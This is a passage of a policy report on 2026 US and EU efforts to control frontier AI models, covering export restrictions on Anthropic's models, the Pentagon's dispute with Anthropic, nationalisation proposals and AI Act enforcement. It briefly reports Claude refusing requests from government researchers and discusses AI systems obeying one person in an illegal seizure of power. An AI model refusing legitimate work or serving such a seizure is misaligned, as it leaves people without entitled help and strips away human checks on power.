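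The government gained more in access. Anthropic promised designated agencies expanded early access to its most important models and their safeguards, staff to work beside the government's testers, and computing power for their research. It also promised to show officials its reports on misuse before publishing them. Some of this expanded on work Anthropic was already doing with the government, and the company might have offered the rest anyway. But it made the promises on the day the controls ended, knowing that Lutnick could reimpose them.

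Anthropic said in its June statement that the government should be able to block unsafe deployments through a statutory process that is "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts". It objected that the order had not followed such a process.

### OpenAI waits for permission

While Fable was offline, the government asked OpenAI to limit its next model, GPT-5.6, to vetted partners. OpenAI agreed, and the restricted stage lasted two weeks. According to Sobhan, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote on 26 June that "this isn't quite the process that we think is optimal".

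It is unclear what process applied to OpenAI. The agencies had until August to design the voluntary framework, so OpenAI was waiting under rules that did not yet exist. The delay also did not match the order. Trump had asked for time before a developer shares a model with trusted partners, but the partners already had GPT-5.6 and the public had to wait. De Mooy writes that nobody had defined when the review period started, what could justify extending it, or what would happen when it ended. She finds no legal basis for the process, only government pressure and the companies' likely judgement that resisting would be worse for them than complying.

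OpenAI had just seen from Anthropic's case what might happen if it resisted. Bove cites a Politico report that Amodei had resisted requests to take Fable off the market voluntarily. If those requests came before the directive, OpenAI had good reason to treat its own request as an order.

### The unpublished framework

On 3 August a White House official confirmed that the framework was final and that industry representatives would come in the next day to discuss it, according to CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*. The official gave no details about its contents. Constantin (2026) reported in *The White House says its AI framework is done* that the White House also refused to say who had seen the document or when companies would start using it.

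Most of what the public knows about the framework comes from three unnamed people who spoke to Axios, as reported in The Blaze's *Trump writes new rules to stop rogue AI* (2026). They said it covers closed models with advanced abilities and exempts open ones. They also said the developer hosts the model in a secure environment for the review, and its own employees have only limited use of it for 30 days. This limit would matter a great deal because developers use new models to build the next ones. It would also burden developers enough that a voluntary programme might struggle to enforce it. The evidence for it is weak, however, because the claim is anonymous and second-hand.

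The exemption for open models is hard to defend on security grounds. Anthropic could switch off Fable in an evening, but nobody can recall a model's weights once people have downloaded them, so a review before release matters more for an open-weight model than for a closed one. The administration may have had practical reasons for the exemption. It cannot make Chinese developers submit their models, so a review would cover only American open-weight models and burden the Chinese models' main competitors.

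Secrecy also favours large companies. Stan (2026), in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*, reports that the White House largely left out open-source developers when it showed the framework to industry, and that a coalition from the left and right wants the framework published. A small developer may be exempt today, but it cannot check the terms of its exemption or plan for when it builds a closed model.

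The framework was still secret on 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. It was still secret on 13 October, when Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, asked whether it stops developers from sharing models with foreign governments. The question already mattered in practice, because Britain's institute had temporarily lost early access to new American models in September.

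### A turn to self-policing

Trump's next step relied on the companies to supervise themselves. On 29 September he signed a one-page accord at the White House with leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and xAI. NDTV Profit's *'Robust Internal Control'* (2026) lists its four measures:

- Each company monitors what its models can do and how they behave, during training as well as after release.
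- An internal team makes sure that these controls work.
- An independent external auditor assesses them.
- An independent committee of the board receives the reports and sees that the company fixes any problems.

The accord goes beyond the executive order in some ways, since it covers biological and chemical threats as well as hacking, and it applies to training. But the reports go to the company's own board, and the accord has no penalties and doesn't specify who chooses the auditors or what standards they apply. Trump called it "morally binding" and spoke of a committee of about ten people to oversee it, according to Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard (2026), in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*.

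Officials and the accord's signatories met again on 3 December and set a timetable. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reports that each company agreed to form its internal team and hire an auditor by 31 December. Minimum standards for internal controls should be in place by 31 January 2027, and the companies will aim to have their board committees meet by then too. Hiring an auditor within four weeks is possible but leaves little time to agree on what the auditor should look for.

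### De facto licensing

Conner, who works on technology policy at the Center for American Progress, calls the result a de facto licensing system in the title of his article for the legal publication Lawfare, meaning that developers wait for government consent before release although no law requires it. The lawyers had warned in their June briefing on Mondaq that participation might be almost compulsory, because a company that stayed out could damage its reputation and attract the attention of national security officials.

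The delay of GPT-5.6 is the best evidence that the system amounts to "de facto licensing". OpenAI had a finished product and a commercial reason to sell it, but held it back because officials asked. The conditions on Anthropic are further evidence, since they cover future models and come with a threat. But section 3(c) of the order still rules out compulsory licensing under the framework, and there is no public case of a developer being penalized for declining a review. The system also seems to leave out open-weight developers. The term therefore fits only a few large closed developers.

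For those few, the system lacks the main benefit of a licence, which is knowing that they may sell their product. Anthropic worked with the US government for weeks before the launch to test Fable's safeguards, but the government restricted the model three days after it went on sale. A developer can therefore wait for consent, receive it and still have its model restricted.

Juan Londoño, an analyst at the libertarian Cato Institute, warned that giving officials a say in who gets early access could enable "weaponization" against companies in conflict with the administration, Tom's Hardware reports. Anthropic was already in such a conflict because it was suing over the Pentagon's decision to label it a supply-chain risk.

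The evidence that the feud caused the directive is circumstantial. The government treated OpenAI much more gently than Anthropic, with a request and a two-week delay instead of an order and a shutdown. But OpenAI agreed to what officials asked and Anthropic apparently did not, so the difference may reflect the companies' responses rather than the administration's grudges. A written explanation of each decision would have made favouritism easier to detect or disprove.

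### Export law and an online service

Lutnick's power over Fable came from the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 and its regulations, which the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) administers. In later letters, he wrote that a licence was "no longer required", so the June directive was technically a licence requirement rather than a ban. The marketing firm Digital Applied (2026) identifies it as an "is informed" notice, a letter that lets BIS impose a licence requirement on one company without issuing a general rule. Digital Applied is a weak source on a point of law, but its reading fits the wording of Lutnick's letters.

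Export law has covered software and technical data for decades, as Hoefer notes, but it is unclear whether it covers a service. When someone in Toronto asks Fable a question, the model's parameters stay on a server and only an answer crosses the border. Reddie writes that traditional controls assume an item moves from one jurisdiction to another, whereas here the user gets access to a capability without possessing the technology. The government can reply that access is what an adversary wants. That is a good reason for Congress to control access, but it does not settle whether Congress already has.

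BIS's past guidance makes the government's position harder to defend. BIS had long advised that providing computing power falls outside the export rules, because the provider is not sending the user any commodity, software or technology. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) quotes this guidance and adds that BIS had backed a bill to extend its authority to remote access, apparently because it thought it needed new legislation to do so. The guidance is about renting chips, not using models, but the same reasoning readily applies, since a user of Fable doesn't receive the model, just as a data centre's customer doesn't receive the chips.

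No court ruled on the question, because Anthropic complied and the controls ended within three weeks. In November BIS issued an interim rule that restricts remote access to advanced chips. The rule also formally cancels the Biden administration's unenforced control on the export of model parameters, according to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026). With that control gone, developers have less written guidance on when they need a licence than they had in January 2025, while Lutnick's June letter reserves the power to restrict Anthropic's models again.

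### Did events outrun the rules?

The best defence of the administration is that it had no time for a better process. An ordinary regulation requires a public draft and a comment period, and Fable had been on sale for three days. Hoefer, who is critical of the outcome, accepts that policy for a new technology often starts with individual decisions because events move faster than rule-making. He worries that each decision becomes a precedent, until the precedents work like a rule that nobody debated.

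The defence works for the evening of 12 June. If officials sincerely believed that a foreign power was about to use the model for attacks, they were right to act first and explain later. The defence is weaker for the following weeks, when they could have published the letter and a summary of their reasons with the sensitive parts removed.

November's chip rule also shows that the government can act quickly and still publish its rules. BIS published the rule on 15 November, it took effect four days later, and the public has 60 days to comment. The need for speed does not justify keeping the August framework secret, because officials had 60 days to write it and met their deadline.

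De Mooy says a proper review would need a time limit after which the model is released by default, a written reason for each decision, and a right of appeal to another authority. These requirements would not have stopped the government from restricting Fable on 12 June, but they would have made it explain why and let Anthropic appeal to someone outside Lutnick's office.

### What the government had and what it lacked

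The government's main strength was its legal authority. However a court might have ruled on the directive, the government needed only one letter to take two frontier models offline worldwide on the day it arrived. It also acted quickly, restricting a model three days after its release, though it took six times as long to reverse the decision.

The government's information was much worse. It had worked with Anthropic on Fable's safeguards for weeks before the launch, but the report that alarmed officials came from Amazon after the release. They learned of the problem because Amazon happened to look for it and its chief executive chose to tell them. Amazon might have told only Anthropic, as security researchers commonly do.

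The government had the necessary expertise, but that expertise did not determine the outcome. Testers needed to check whether weaker models could do what Fable had done, and CAISI had made a similar comparison in 2025 between DeepSeek's models and American ones. Anthropic said on the evening of the directive that other models had the same abilities. Either the government's testers knew this and the directive went ahead anyway, or it was issued without waiting for them to find out. Hoefer argues that the US lacked a published standard linking test results to consequences. Under such a standard, officials would have to show which finding justified restricting a model before they restricted it.

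Money mattered little in June because sending a letter costs almost nothing, but it matters more for the regular reviews that the order calls for. The order provides no new funding for them, and Anthropic has promised the government's testers some of its own computing power and staff. The offer is generous, but the quality of the reviews will then depend partly on a company under review.

Coordination was poor. Under the order, the Treasury, the NSA and CISA lead the review system, and the Commerce Department has only a consulting role through NIST. Yet Commerce restricted Fable, under a different law. The pattern continued in November, when the Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) described the chip rule as "written by and at the direction of" the Treasury and the National Security Council. WilmerHale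 takes this unusual wording as a sign that agencies disagreed about whether to issue the rule. A developer preparing its next release has to satisfy all these offices without knowing which will decide.

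## The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic and proposals for state control

Three months before the Commerce Department restricted Anthropic's models, the Department of War, still widely called the Pentagon, tried to shut the company out of government work. The Pentagon was an Anthropic customer and relied on the company's model, Claude, for intelligence analysis. In this dispute, a government needed a private company's AI but could not get it on the terms it wanted.

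### The contract and the two restrictions

American defence and intelligence agencies began using Claude in 2024. The US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) sets out the undisputed facts of the case. The Pentagon gave Anthropic a top-secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting, and in July 2025 awarded it a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. Agencies used Claude Gov, whose terms were looser than those of the commercial version and allowed offensive hacking and the analysis of foreign intelligence. The terms still prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which an AI system kills without a person making the decision.

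Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing these prohibitions. It could not see what the Pentagon asked Claude Gov to do, so it had to trust the Pentagon to keep to the contract.

In autumn 2025 the Pentagon and Anthropic discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil, a new Pentagon platform. The Pentagon asked Anthropic to drop every restriction and allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of them but kept the two prohibitions. In January 2026 Secretary of War Pete Hegseth ordered his department to put an "any lawful use" clause into every contract for AI services.

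The Pentagon held that Congress and the courts set the limits on military action, and that a supplier should not add its own. Axios' *Pentagon blacklists Anthropic, labels AI company "supply chain risk"* (2026) reports that the Pentagon also argued that mass surveillance and autonomous weaponry have many grey areas, and that the military cannot argue each case with a company. Emil Michael, the under secretary who led the talks, recalled Anthropic saying in December that the Pentagon could call in real time to ask for an exception. Anthropic may have meant this as a concession, but Michael took it as a demand for a role in approving operations.

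Anthropic agreed that military decisions belong to the government, but said that Claude was not reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare and that AI enables kinds of surveillance that existing law does not address. For example, an agency may be able to buy records of Americans' movements lawfully but have too few analysts to study them all, a limit that AI could remove. Amodei repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier if it could not accept the terms.

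The Pentagon is right that a company's terms of service are a poor substitute for a surveillance law. But Anthropic had no obligation to sell a product for uses it considered unsafe, and "all lawful uses" is a weak assurance when the objection is that the law is out of date.

In a November television interview quoted in Freedom Bunker's *“Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026), Michael described the disagreement more broadly, saying Anthropic's terms ruled out battlefield management and weapons development. That is hard to reconcile with the court's account, in which only two restrictions remained in dispute.

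### The blacklisting

On 24 February 2026 Hegseth gave Amodei three days to accept. If Anthropic refused, he would designate it a supply-chain risk, a label the government normally reserves for companies tied to foreign adversaries. Alternatively, he might treat the company as essential to national security, rather than a danger to it, and use the Defense Production Act to make it provide Claude without restrictions.

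Amodei refused publicly on 26 February. The next afternoon President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, giving the Pentagon and some others six months to phase it out. Hegseth then announced the designation and added that no company doing business with the military could do any business with Anthropic. Government lawyers later conceded that this ban had no basis in statute.

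The written justification came afterwards, in a four-page memorandum by Michael dated 2 March. Hegseth signed the formal designation the next day. On 4 March, Michael emailed Amodei about a new contract and wrote that "we are very close here".

Losing the $200 million contract would not have hurt Anthropic much, since by the third quarter of 2026 that was little more than a day's revenue. The threat to its other business was far more serious. Over 100 corporate customers contacted the company in alarm, and it estimated that the measures could cost it billions of dollars in 2026. The Pentagon had far more leverage as a customer of companies that used Claude than as a buyer of Claude itself.

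### Two laws and two rulings

Hegseth relied on two procurement laws, and Anthropic challenged his use of each in a separate court on 9 March. In San Francisco, Judge Rita Lin suspended the measures on 26 March and ruled for Anthropic on 27 August. The law in her case, section 3252, covers the risk that an adversary will sabotage or subvert a national security system. Lin found that openly insisting on contract terms is nothing like sabotage.

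The government's account of the danger also changed during the case. Michael first warned that Anthropic might switch Claude off during a military operation. After Anthropic submitted evidence that it cannot access a model once the Pentagon has installed it, the government instead cited the risk that the company would tamper with a future version. Lin concluded that officials had punished Anthropic for criticising them, in violation of the First Amendment, and had denied it due process. She also said the Pentagon was free to choose another supplier.

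The D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, heard the case under the second law, the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018. In April the court refused to suspend the designation. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, it weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against having judges manage military procurement during a war. On 25 September it ruled two to one for the Pentagon.

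The majority held that this law does not require a bad motive. The judges had no reason to doubt the company's "noble intentions", according to ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026). They asked only whether Hegseth could reasonably fear that Claude would fail to do what the Pentagon needed. Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026) reports that their evidence included Claude's refusal to answer researchers at one agency. That agency appears to be the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, which had been using the commercial version of Claude. Anthropic had worked with it to fix the problem.

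Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, writing that the law does not cover "a contractor’s honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions", according to ABC News' *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk* (2026).

The majority's reasoning is too broad, since it could apply to almost any AI developer. All the leading developers train their models to refuse some requests, and none can fully predict what a model will do. Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* reported that Judge Neomi Rao called the technology a "fundamental black box" at the hearing in May, a description that applies equally to the models the Pentagon bought instead. In its request for a rehearing, quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026), Anthropic argues that the ruling gives the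 secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors.

On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case. The government opposed the request on 18 November, saying that the case raises no broadly significant legal question (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Morse (2026, *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*) expects the court to agree, because it has reversed pro-executive rulings in three major cases since 2018. No decision had been reported by early December.

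For now, the Pentagon can exclude Claude from its own work and from the work contractors do for it, but other agencies may use Claude. *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, 2026) notes that the government only had to win once to create risks for everyone involved.

### How long it took to remove Claude

The United States and Israel attacked Iran the day after Hegseth announced the designation, and the US military was using Claude in the war. On 17 March the Pentagon's chief AI officer said it would take more than a month even to start moving those operations to other models, according to Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon Moving to Replace Anthropic Amid AI Feud, Official Says* (2026).

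The six months ended in late August, but people familiar with the matter told the BBC that the military was still using Claude in late September. The Pentagon said on 5 October that it had stopped. MyJoyOnline's *Pentagon stops using Anthropic AI tools after blacklisting company, BBC told* reports that Claude was embedded in Maven, the Pentagon's main platform for organising intelligence, which Palantir operates. Lauren Kahn, a former defence official, told the BBC that the delay showed such tools are "not just plug and play".

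Palantir's technology chief, Shyam Sankar, said that replacing Claude had no operational impact (Stan, 2026, *Palantir's Shyam Sankar says the Pentagon has replaced Anthropic's AI*). But Palantir had an interest in saying so, because its customer had ordered the change and its own platform had to keep working.

The Pentagon replaced Claude in wartime, though the switch took just over seven months. It signed contracts with Google, xAI and OpenAI while it phased Claude out. A government with several suppliers can eventually do without any one of them, whereas Groves could not easily have replaced DuPont during the Manhattan Project.

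Other parts of the government grew closer to Anthropic during the same months. After the company announced Claude Mythos Preview in April, Amodei and senior White House officials discussed working together, and news reports said the National Security Agency and NASA had begun deploying the model. One person told the BBC that Pentagon employees also used Mythos models throughout the dispute. Trump had written in February that "We don't need it", but the government apparently found the model's hacking ability too useful to give up.

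In November, Michael said the Pentagon was not using Claude for "war activities" or for the things Anthropic refuses to do. This was a narrower claim than October's statement that all use had stopped, because it did not rule out other uses.

### What the law can compel

Procurement is the simplest tool, but also the weakest when the government needs the product. The Pentagon can propose any lawful contract terms, but it cannot make a company accept them. Its bargaining power depends on whether it has another supplier and how much the company wants the sale.

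A supply-chain designation can exclude a company from sensitive systems, both as a direct supplier and as a subcontractor, but it cannot make the company provide anything. It also does not bar the company from the rest of the government or stop defence contractors from using its products in unrelated work. The government can use it to punish a supplier or remove a dangerous one, but using it against a supplier the military relies on makes the military's problem worse until the military finds a replacement.

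The Defense Production Act comes closer to what Hegseth wanted. Congress passed it in 1950, during the Korean War. It lets the president require companies to accept defence orders and fill them first. It also lets the government finance production and collect information from industry. The Biden administration used that last power in 2023 to require developers to report on their largest training runs.

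It is unclear whether the act could have removed Anthropic's two restrictions. Commerce Department rules let a supplier reject an order for something it does not supply, or from a buyer who will not meet its regular terms of sale. Anthropic could argue that its usage policy is one of those terms. The government could reply that the phrase refers to commercial matters such as payment, and that it was ordering an existing product, Claude Gov. That reply is weaker if the Pentagon wants a model trained to behave differently, because Anthropic would have to make a new product. Hegseth did not carry out the threat, so no court had to decide the question.

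The government could also buy a company or take its assets, but the Fifth Amendment requires it to pay fair compensation for property it takes. When Anthropic went public in November, Michael's interviewer put its value at almost $2 trillion, about twice the annual American defence budget. Buying part of a company costs less but may bring little control. In 2025 the government took a stake of about a tenth in Intel, the chipmaker, and agreed to vote with the company's board on most matters.

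The president cannot seize a company merely because it is important. In April 1952 President Truman ordered his commerce secretary to take over most of the country's steel mills to prevent a strike during the Korean War. The Supreme Court ruled against him in June, by six votes to three, in *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer*. It held that such an order needs authority from an act of Congress or the Constitution, and Truman had neither. In 1947 Congress had considered letting presidents seize plants in labour disputes and decided against it. The original Defense Production Act gave the president a limited power to requisition property, but Truman had not followed its procedures, and Congress let that power lapse in 1953.

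Congress could pass a new law authorizing the government to take over an AI company. President Wilson took over the railways in 1917 under a statute, and the government ran them for 26 months. Without a statute, a president who seized an AI company today would face much the same objection that Truman did when he seized the steel mills in 1952.

In 2026, Anthropic cited the steel case to challenge Trump's order that agencies stop using Claude. Lin rejected that part of its claim because the company had not shown that the president lacked authority to give agencies such an order. The precedent limits a president's power to take a company's property far more than the power to refuse to buy its products.

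### Control by small steps

Because outright seizure is so difficult, some researchers expect state control to grow in other ways. In *Soft Nationalization* (2024), Deric Cheng and Corin Katzke of the research group Convergence Analysis argue that the American government will probably bring AI companies under its influence through many measures instead of one takeover. As its concerns grow, it can attach conditions to contracts, impose security requirements, limit exports and oversee the companies' decisions. Each step costs less than buying a company and leaves the company's staff and investors in place.

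The events of 2026 mostly support this prediction. The government owned no shares in Anthropic or OpenAI, yet it demanded new contract terms, blacklisted a supplier, used export controls to restrict two models, and obtained promises of early access to future ones. In September it also persuaded the leading companies to accept outside auditors.

The measures were uncoordinated, however. The Pentagon was removing Claude while other agencies were adopting Mythos, and the Commerce Department then restricted Mythos for separate reasons. Most of the measures let officials stop or delay something, but few let them decide what a company builds. Many partial controls may therefore reduce a company's freedom without giving the government more ability to direct it.

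Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, expects much closer state control. In *Situational Awareness* (2024) he predicted that by 2027 or 2028 there would be some form of government project to build superintelligence. He thought officials would act once AI was clearly decisive for military power, China was close behind, and private companies could not protect their models from spies. He suggested that the companies might work with the government much as large defence contractors do, without being formally nationalised.

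Parts of this have come true. Mythos did alarm officials, but they responded with a voluntary review system and a temporary export restriction. Full control would probably require a greater shock, such as an attack that killed many people or the theft of a leading model, and a Congress willing to fund it. It would also be more likely if one company pulled far ahead, because the government could no longer switch suppliers as it did this year.

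### Whether ownership would bring expertise

A state that took over a frontier developer would get its computers and model parameters, but not necessarily its researchers, because the law cannot force them to stay. A finished model does not improve by itself. As the US District Court for the Northern District of California noted, Anthropic has to train a new model to replace an old one. A new model takes the lead every couple of months, so without the researchers, the government's model would soon be outdated.

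Many researchers would probably stay if the pay and the work remained good. The government already owns nuclear weapons laboratories that contractors run, so government ownership would not require civil service pay. But some AI researchers have moral objections to military work, and 38 employees of major AI companies filed a brief supporting Anthropic in the California case. They are a tiny share of the workforce, and signing a brief is much easier than resigning, so this is only modest evidence of how many would leave.

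Security rules might drive out more people than moral objections would. American security clearances are generally open only to citizens, and frontier developers employ many people who aren't citizens. A state-owned developer could exempt its foreign researchers from needing clearances, but that would weaken the protection against spies that Aschenbrenner wants from state control.

A company under state control might also become slower. The Pentagon took 18 months just to vet Anthropic. Wartime urgency can shorten such procedures, as it did for the Manhattan Project. But a government would lose much of what it had bought if it applied its ordinary hiring and purchasing rules to a company that succeeds by moving fast.

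Government ownership would also remove an independent check, because testing bodies such as CAISI would be examining their own government's product. Officials who had spent trillions of dollars on it would not welcome bad results. The US Atomic Energy Commission had the same conflict of interest because it both promoted nuclear power and regulated its safety. Congress abolished it in 1974 and gave the two jobs to separate agencies.

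The public would also lose a source of information. Michael's memorandum and his emails with Amodei became public because Anthropic sued. The head of a state laboratory who objected to an order could resign or complain to Congress, but could not easily sue the president.

### The danger of full control

Amodei wrote in January 2026 that democracies need firm limits on their own use of AI to prevent "AI-enabled totalitarianism". Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar explain how this could happen in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), published by the research organisation Forethought. A leader who wants to seize power illegally has always needed soldiers and officials to carry out orders, and the attempt can fail if enough of them refuse. If AI systems can do that work and obey one person, such refusals would no longer stop the attempt.

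In Mann's terms, a modern state's infrastructural power depends on large numbers of people, who limit what a ruler can do with it. AI could give a ruler the same reach with far fewer people. Full state control of the best models would make this easier by putting the models under a single chain of command. Mass surveillance and autonomous weapons, the two uses Anthropic refused to allow, are among those that would most help someone trying to hold power without the public's consent.

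But private control has the same weakness. Davidson and his co-authors warn that the head of an AI company could also seize power, and nobody elected Amodei or Sam Altman. Hegseth made a related point in February, saying that "unelected tech executives" should not determine the fate of the armed forces. This is a fair argument against letting companies decide how the military fights, but it does not justify removing every limit on the officials who would decide instead.

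Forethought's *Should there be just one Western AGI project?* (2024) weighs this danger against the benefits of merging the developers. A single project could reduce the pressure to cut corners on safety, as it does in the race model of Armstrong and colleagues. The article tentatively concludes that merging would still be a mistake, mainly because it would concentrate so much power. That judgement seems right for a project that answers only to the president. It seems less clearly right for a project that Congress funds, courts can review and independent testers can access. Those arrangements would, however, have to survive a president who wanted to remove them.

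A company's refusal is a weak safeguard. Anthropic kept its two restrictions at considerable cost, but within about seven months the Pentagon was using other companies' models. If Congress wrote the same restrictions into law, they would apply to the Pentagon whichever model it used, and also to a state-owned laboratory.

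## The European Union's AI Act

The European Union regulates frontier models through the AI Act, which it adopted in June 2024. The Act's duties on developers of general-purpose models took effect in August 2025, but the European Commission, the EU's executive, could not enforce them until 2 August 2026. The Commission's AI Office, which enforces them, is still hiring. Prabhakar and colleagues find that the Act gives risk controls a clear legal basis but depends on adequate institutional capacity. Britain, by contrast, has staff who can test models but needs the companies' consent to do so.

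### Duties on the largest models

The Act applies to any company that puts a general-purpose model on the EU market, wherever the company is based, as the amended text in Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) shows. According to the European Commission's *General-purpose AI obligations under AI Act*, a model counts as general-purpose if it can generate language and its training took more than 10²³ computing operations. The law presumes that a model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations poses systemic risk, meaning it could do large-scale harm to public health, safety, fundamental rights or society. Ten thousand advanced chips, each performing 400 trillion operations a second, would pass 10²⁵ operations in about a month.

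The Act's training-compute threshold is a tenth of the previous American one, so it covers more models. As with the American threshold, a dangerous model can still fall below it if better algorithms reduce the compute it needs. The Commission is reviewing the figure. It can also designate a model as posing systemic risk after an alert from its scientific panel, according to the Future of Life Institute's *The Scientific Panel of Independent Experts*. Officials can therefore regulate a dangerous model below the threshold, but only if someone notices the danger.

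The developer of a systemic-risk model has to notify the Commission that the model exists. The European Commission summarises its other main duties:

- Evaluate the model, which includes attacking it as an adversary would.
- Assess the systemic risks and reduce them.
- Report serious incidents.
- Keep the model secure against theft and tampering.

None of this requires the Commission's approval before release. The developer judges its own model, and officials can check the work afterwards.

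The duties are broad, so the Commission had a voluntary Code of Practice drawn up that explains in more detail how companies can meet them. *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026) reports that Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and the French developer Mistral AI signed the whole code. Elon Musk's xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta did not sign. Meta must still comply with the Act and show in another way that it does.

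### What the Commission can do

Since August, the Commission has been able to compel developers to answer questions and hand over documents. If the answers are insufficient, the AI Office can test the model itself after consulting a board of member-state representatives. It can also test a model to investigate a systemic risk, in particular when the scientific panel has raised an alert. According to the European Commission's *Article 92*, officials may first hold a "structured dialogue" with the developer about its internal tests and safeguards.

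Under the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), officials can demand as much access as the company's own employees have, including access to the source code, the model's parameters and the computers that host it. They can also order the company to switch off logging that would record what they did. A developer that saw the test questions in its logs could train its next model to answer them. Neither AISI nor CAISI has a legal right to comparable access.

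In an emergency, the Commission can keep a model off the EU market before it opens formal proceedings. It must first make an initial finding that the developer has broken the Act, and there must be an urgent risk of serious damage to health, safety or another public interest that the Act protects. This power is the nearest European equivalent of the letter that took Anthropic's models offline in June, except that American officials did not have to identify a breach.

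Fines take longer because the Commission must first send the company its preliminary findings. The company can ask to see the evidence and has at least 21 days to reply, an opportunity Anthropic did not have in June.

The maximum fine is 3% of annual worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, according to PPC Land's *EU draft reveals how Brussels will probe and fine AI model providers*. The €15 million maximum therefore applies only to companies with turnover below €500 million. The 7% maximum that news reports sometimes mention applies to practices the Act bans.

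Anthropic's revenue in the twelve months to September 2026 was about $35 billion, based on its stock-market filing. Three per cent of that is $1.05 billion, or less than six days' revenue at the third quarter's rate. The law uses turnover from the preceding financial year, so a fine decided in 2027 would be based on turnover in 2026. If Anthropic's fourth quarter merely matches its third, revenue for the last three quarters of 2026 alone will be about $45 billion, and the maximum fine will be more than $1.3 billion. A company with Anthropic's spending commitments could absorb that, and would probably worry more about losing its European customers.

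### The AI Office's staff and money

A Commission official told Soares in July that the AI Office had 145 staff in six teams. The regulation and compliance team had 34 and the AI safety team had 38, so only about half of the staff worked in the two teams that matter most for frontier models. About a month earlier, Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology, had said the safety team had over 40 staff, most with technical backgrounds (Pisonero Hernández, in *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office*). Britain's institute had about 90 technical staff in August 2025.

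In *Answer for question E-001868/25*, Virkkunen (2025) told the European Parliament that the Commission aimed to have the equivalent of 202 full-time staff in its AI Office by the end of 2025. Seven months after that date, the office was still more than 50 short of the target. Axel Voss, a member of the Parliament, has argued that the safety and compliance teams alone need at least 200 people.

Money is part of the reason. Euronews (2024) reported that when the Commission set up the office, it had not planned for any additional financing in the EU's 2021 to 2027 budget. Transformer's *Hiring struggles are plaguing the EU AI Office* cites a think tank's estimate of €46.5 million for the office and compares it with the £100 million that Britain's institute started with. It is unclear whether either sum is an annual budget, but Britain's is more than twice as large, even though its institute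 has no law to enforce.

The AI Office's hiring rules do at least as much damage. In 2025 it advertised salaries of $55,000 to $120,000. These were lightly taxed but well below AISI's maximum. Recruits have to be EU citizens, whereas AISI can employ people of almost any nationality in many technical jobs. Hiring took several months, and some candidates accepted other jobs while they waited. At least two people left the AI Office for AISI that year.

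Senior posts were no easier to fill. The AI safety team had no head for its first 18 months, until the Commission chose Matthieu Delescluse, an official with two decades in digital policy (Bertuzzi, 2025, *Matthieu Delescluse appointed AI safety head in EU Commission's AI office*). Applications for lead scientific adviser closed in December 2024. The job was still vacant a year later but has since gone to Alessandro Abate, an Oxford professor, according to Politis' *EU Begins Enforcing New AI Act Rules as Commission Expands Staffing*.

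The AI Office is hiring more people, but slowly. The European Commission's *Job opportunities within the AI Office* (2026) invites applications for about 40 enforcement posts over the course of 2027, if the budget allows. The technical profiles look right, since they cover testing models, breaking their safeguards, auditing them, and protecting their parameters from theft. The terms look less attractive, because the first contract lasts one year, with extensions up to six, and applicants need two EU languages and a pass in the EU's standard selection test. If the Commission fills every post, the two main teams will have about 110 people in total, a little over half the number Voss wanted.

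### Outside experts

A scientific panel makes up for some of this. The European Commission's *AI Scientific Panel* lists 60 independent experts who advise the office on testing and can alert it to systemic risks. The citizenship rule does not apply to them, so the panel includes Yoshua Bengio, the Canadian AI pioneer, and Miles Brundage, an American who used to work at OpenAI. But most members have university jobs, so the panel cannot supervise a dozen companies day to day.

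The office also pays contractors. In May 2025 it opened a €9 million tender, according to MLex's *Contract for systemic risks under AI Act issued by EU Commission* (2025). Five of its six lots each cover one kind of risk: weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks, loss of control, harmful manipulation, and broader harm to society. The winners help officials decide what level of risk is too high and build tests that the Commission keeps private (European Commission's *Artificial Intelligence Act*).

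A consortium led by FAR.AI, a research organisation, won the work on weapons. One of its members, SecureBio (2026), announced the award in February, nine months after the tender opened. SecureBio also writes biological tests for CAISI. Sharing a contractor saves effort, but it also suggests that few organisations can do this work. The Commission must consider whether an outside expert has had a contract with an AI developer in the previous year, and many of the best testers earn their living from such contracts.

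### Agents that left their tests

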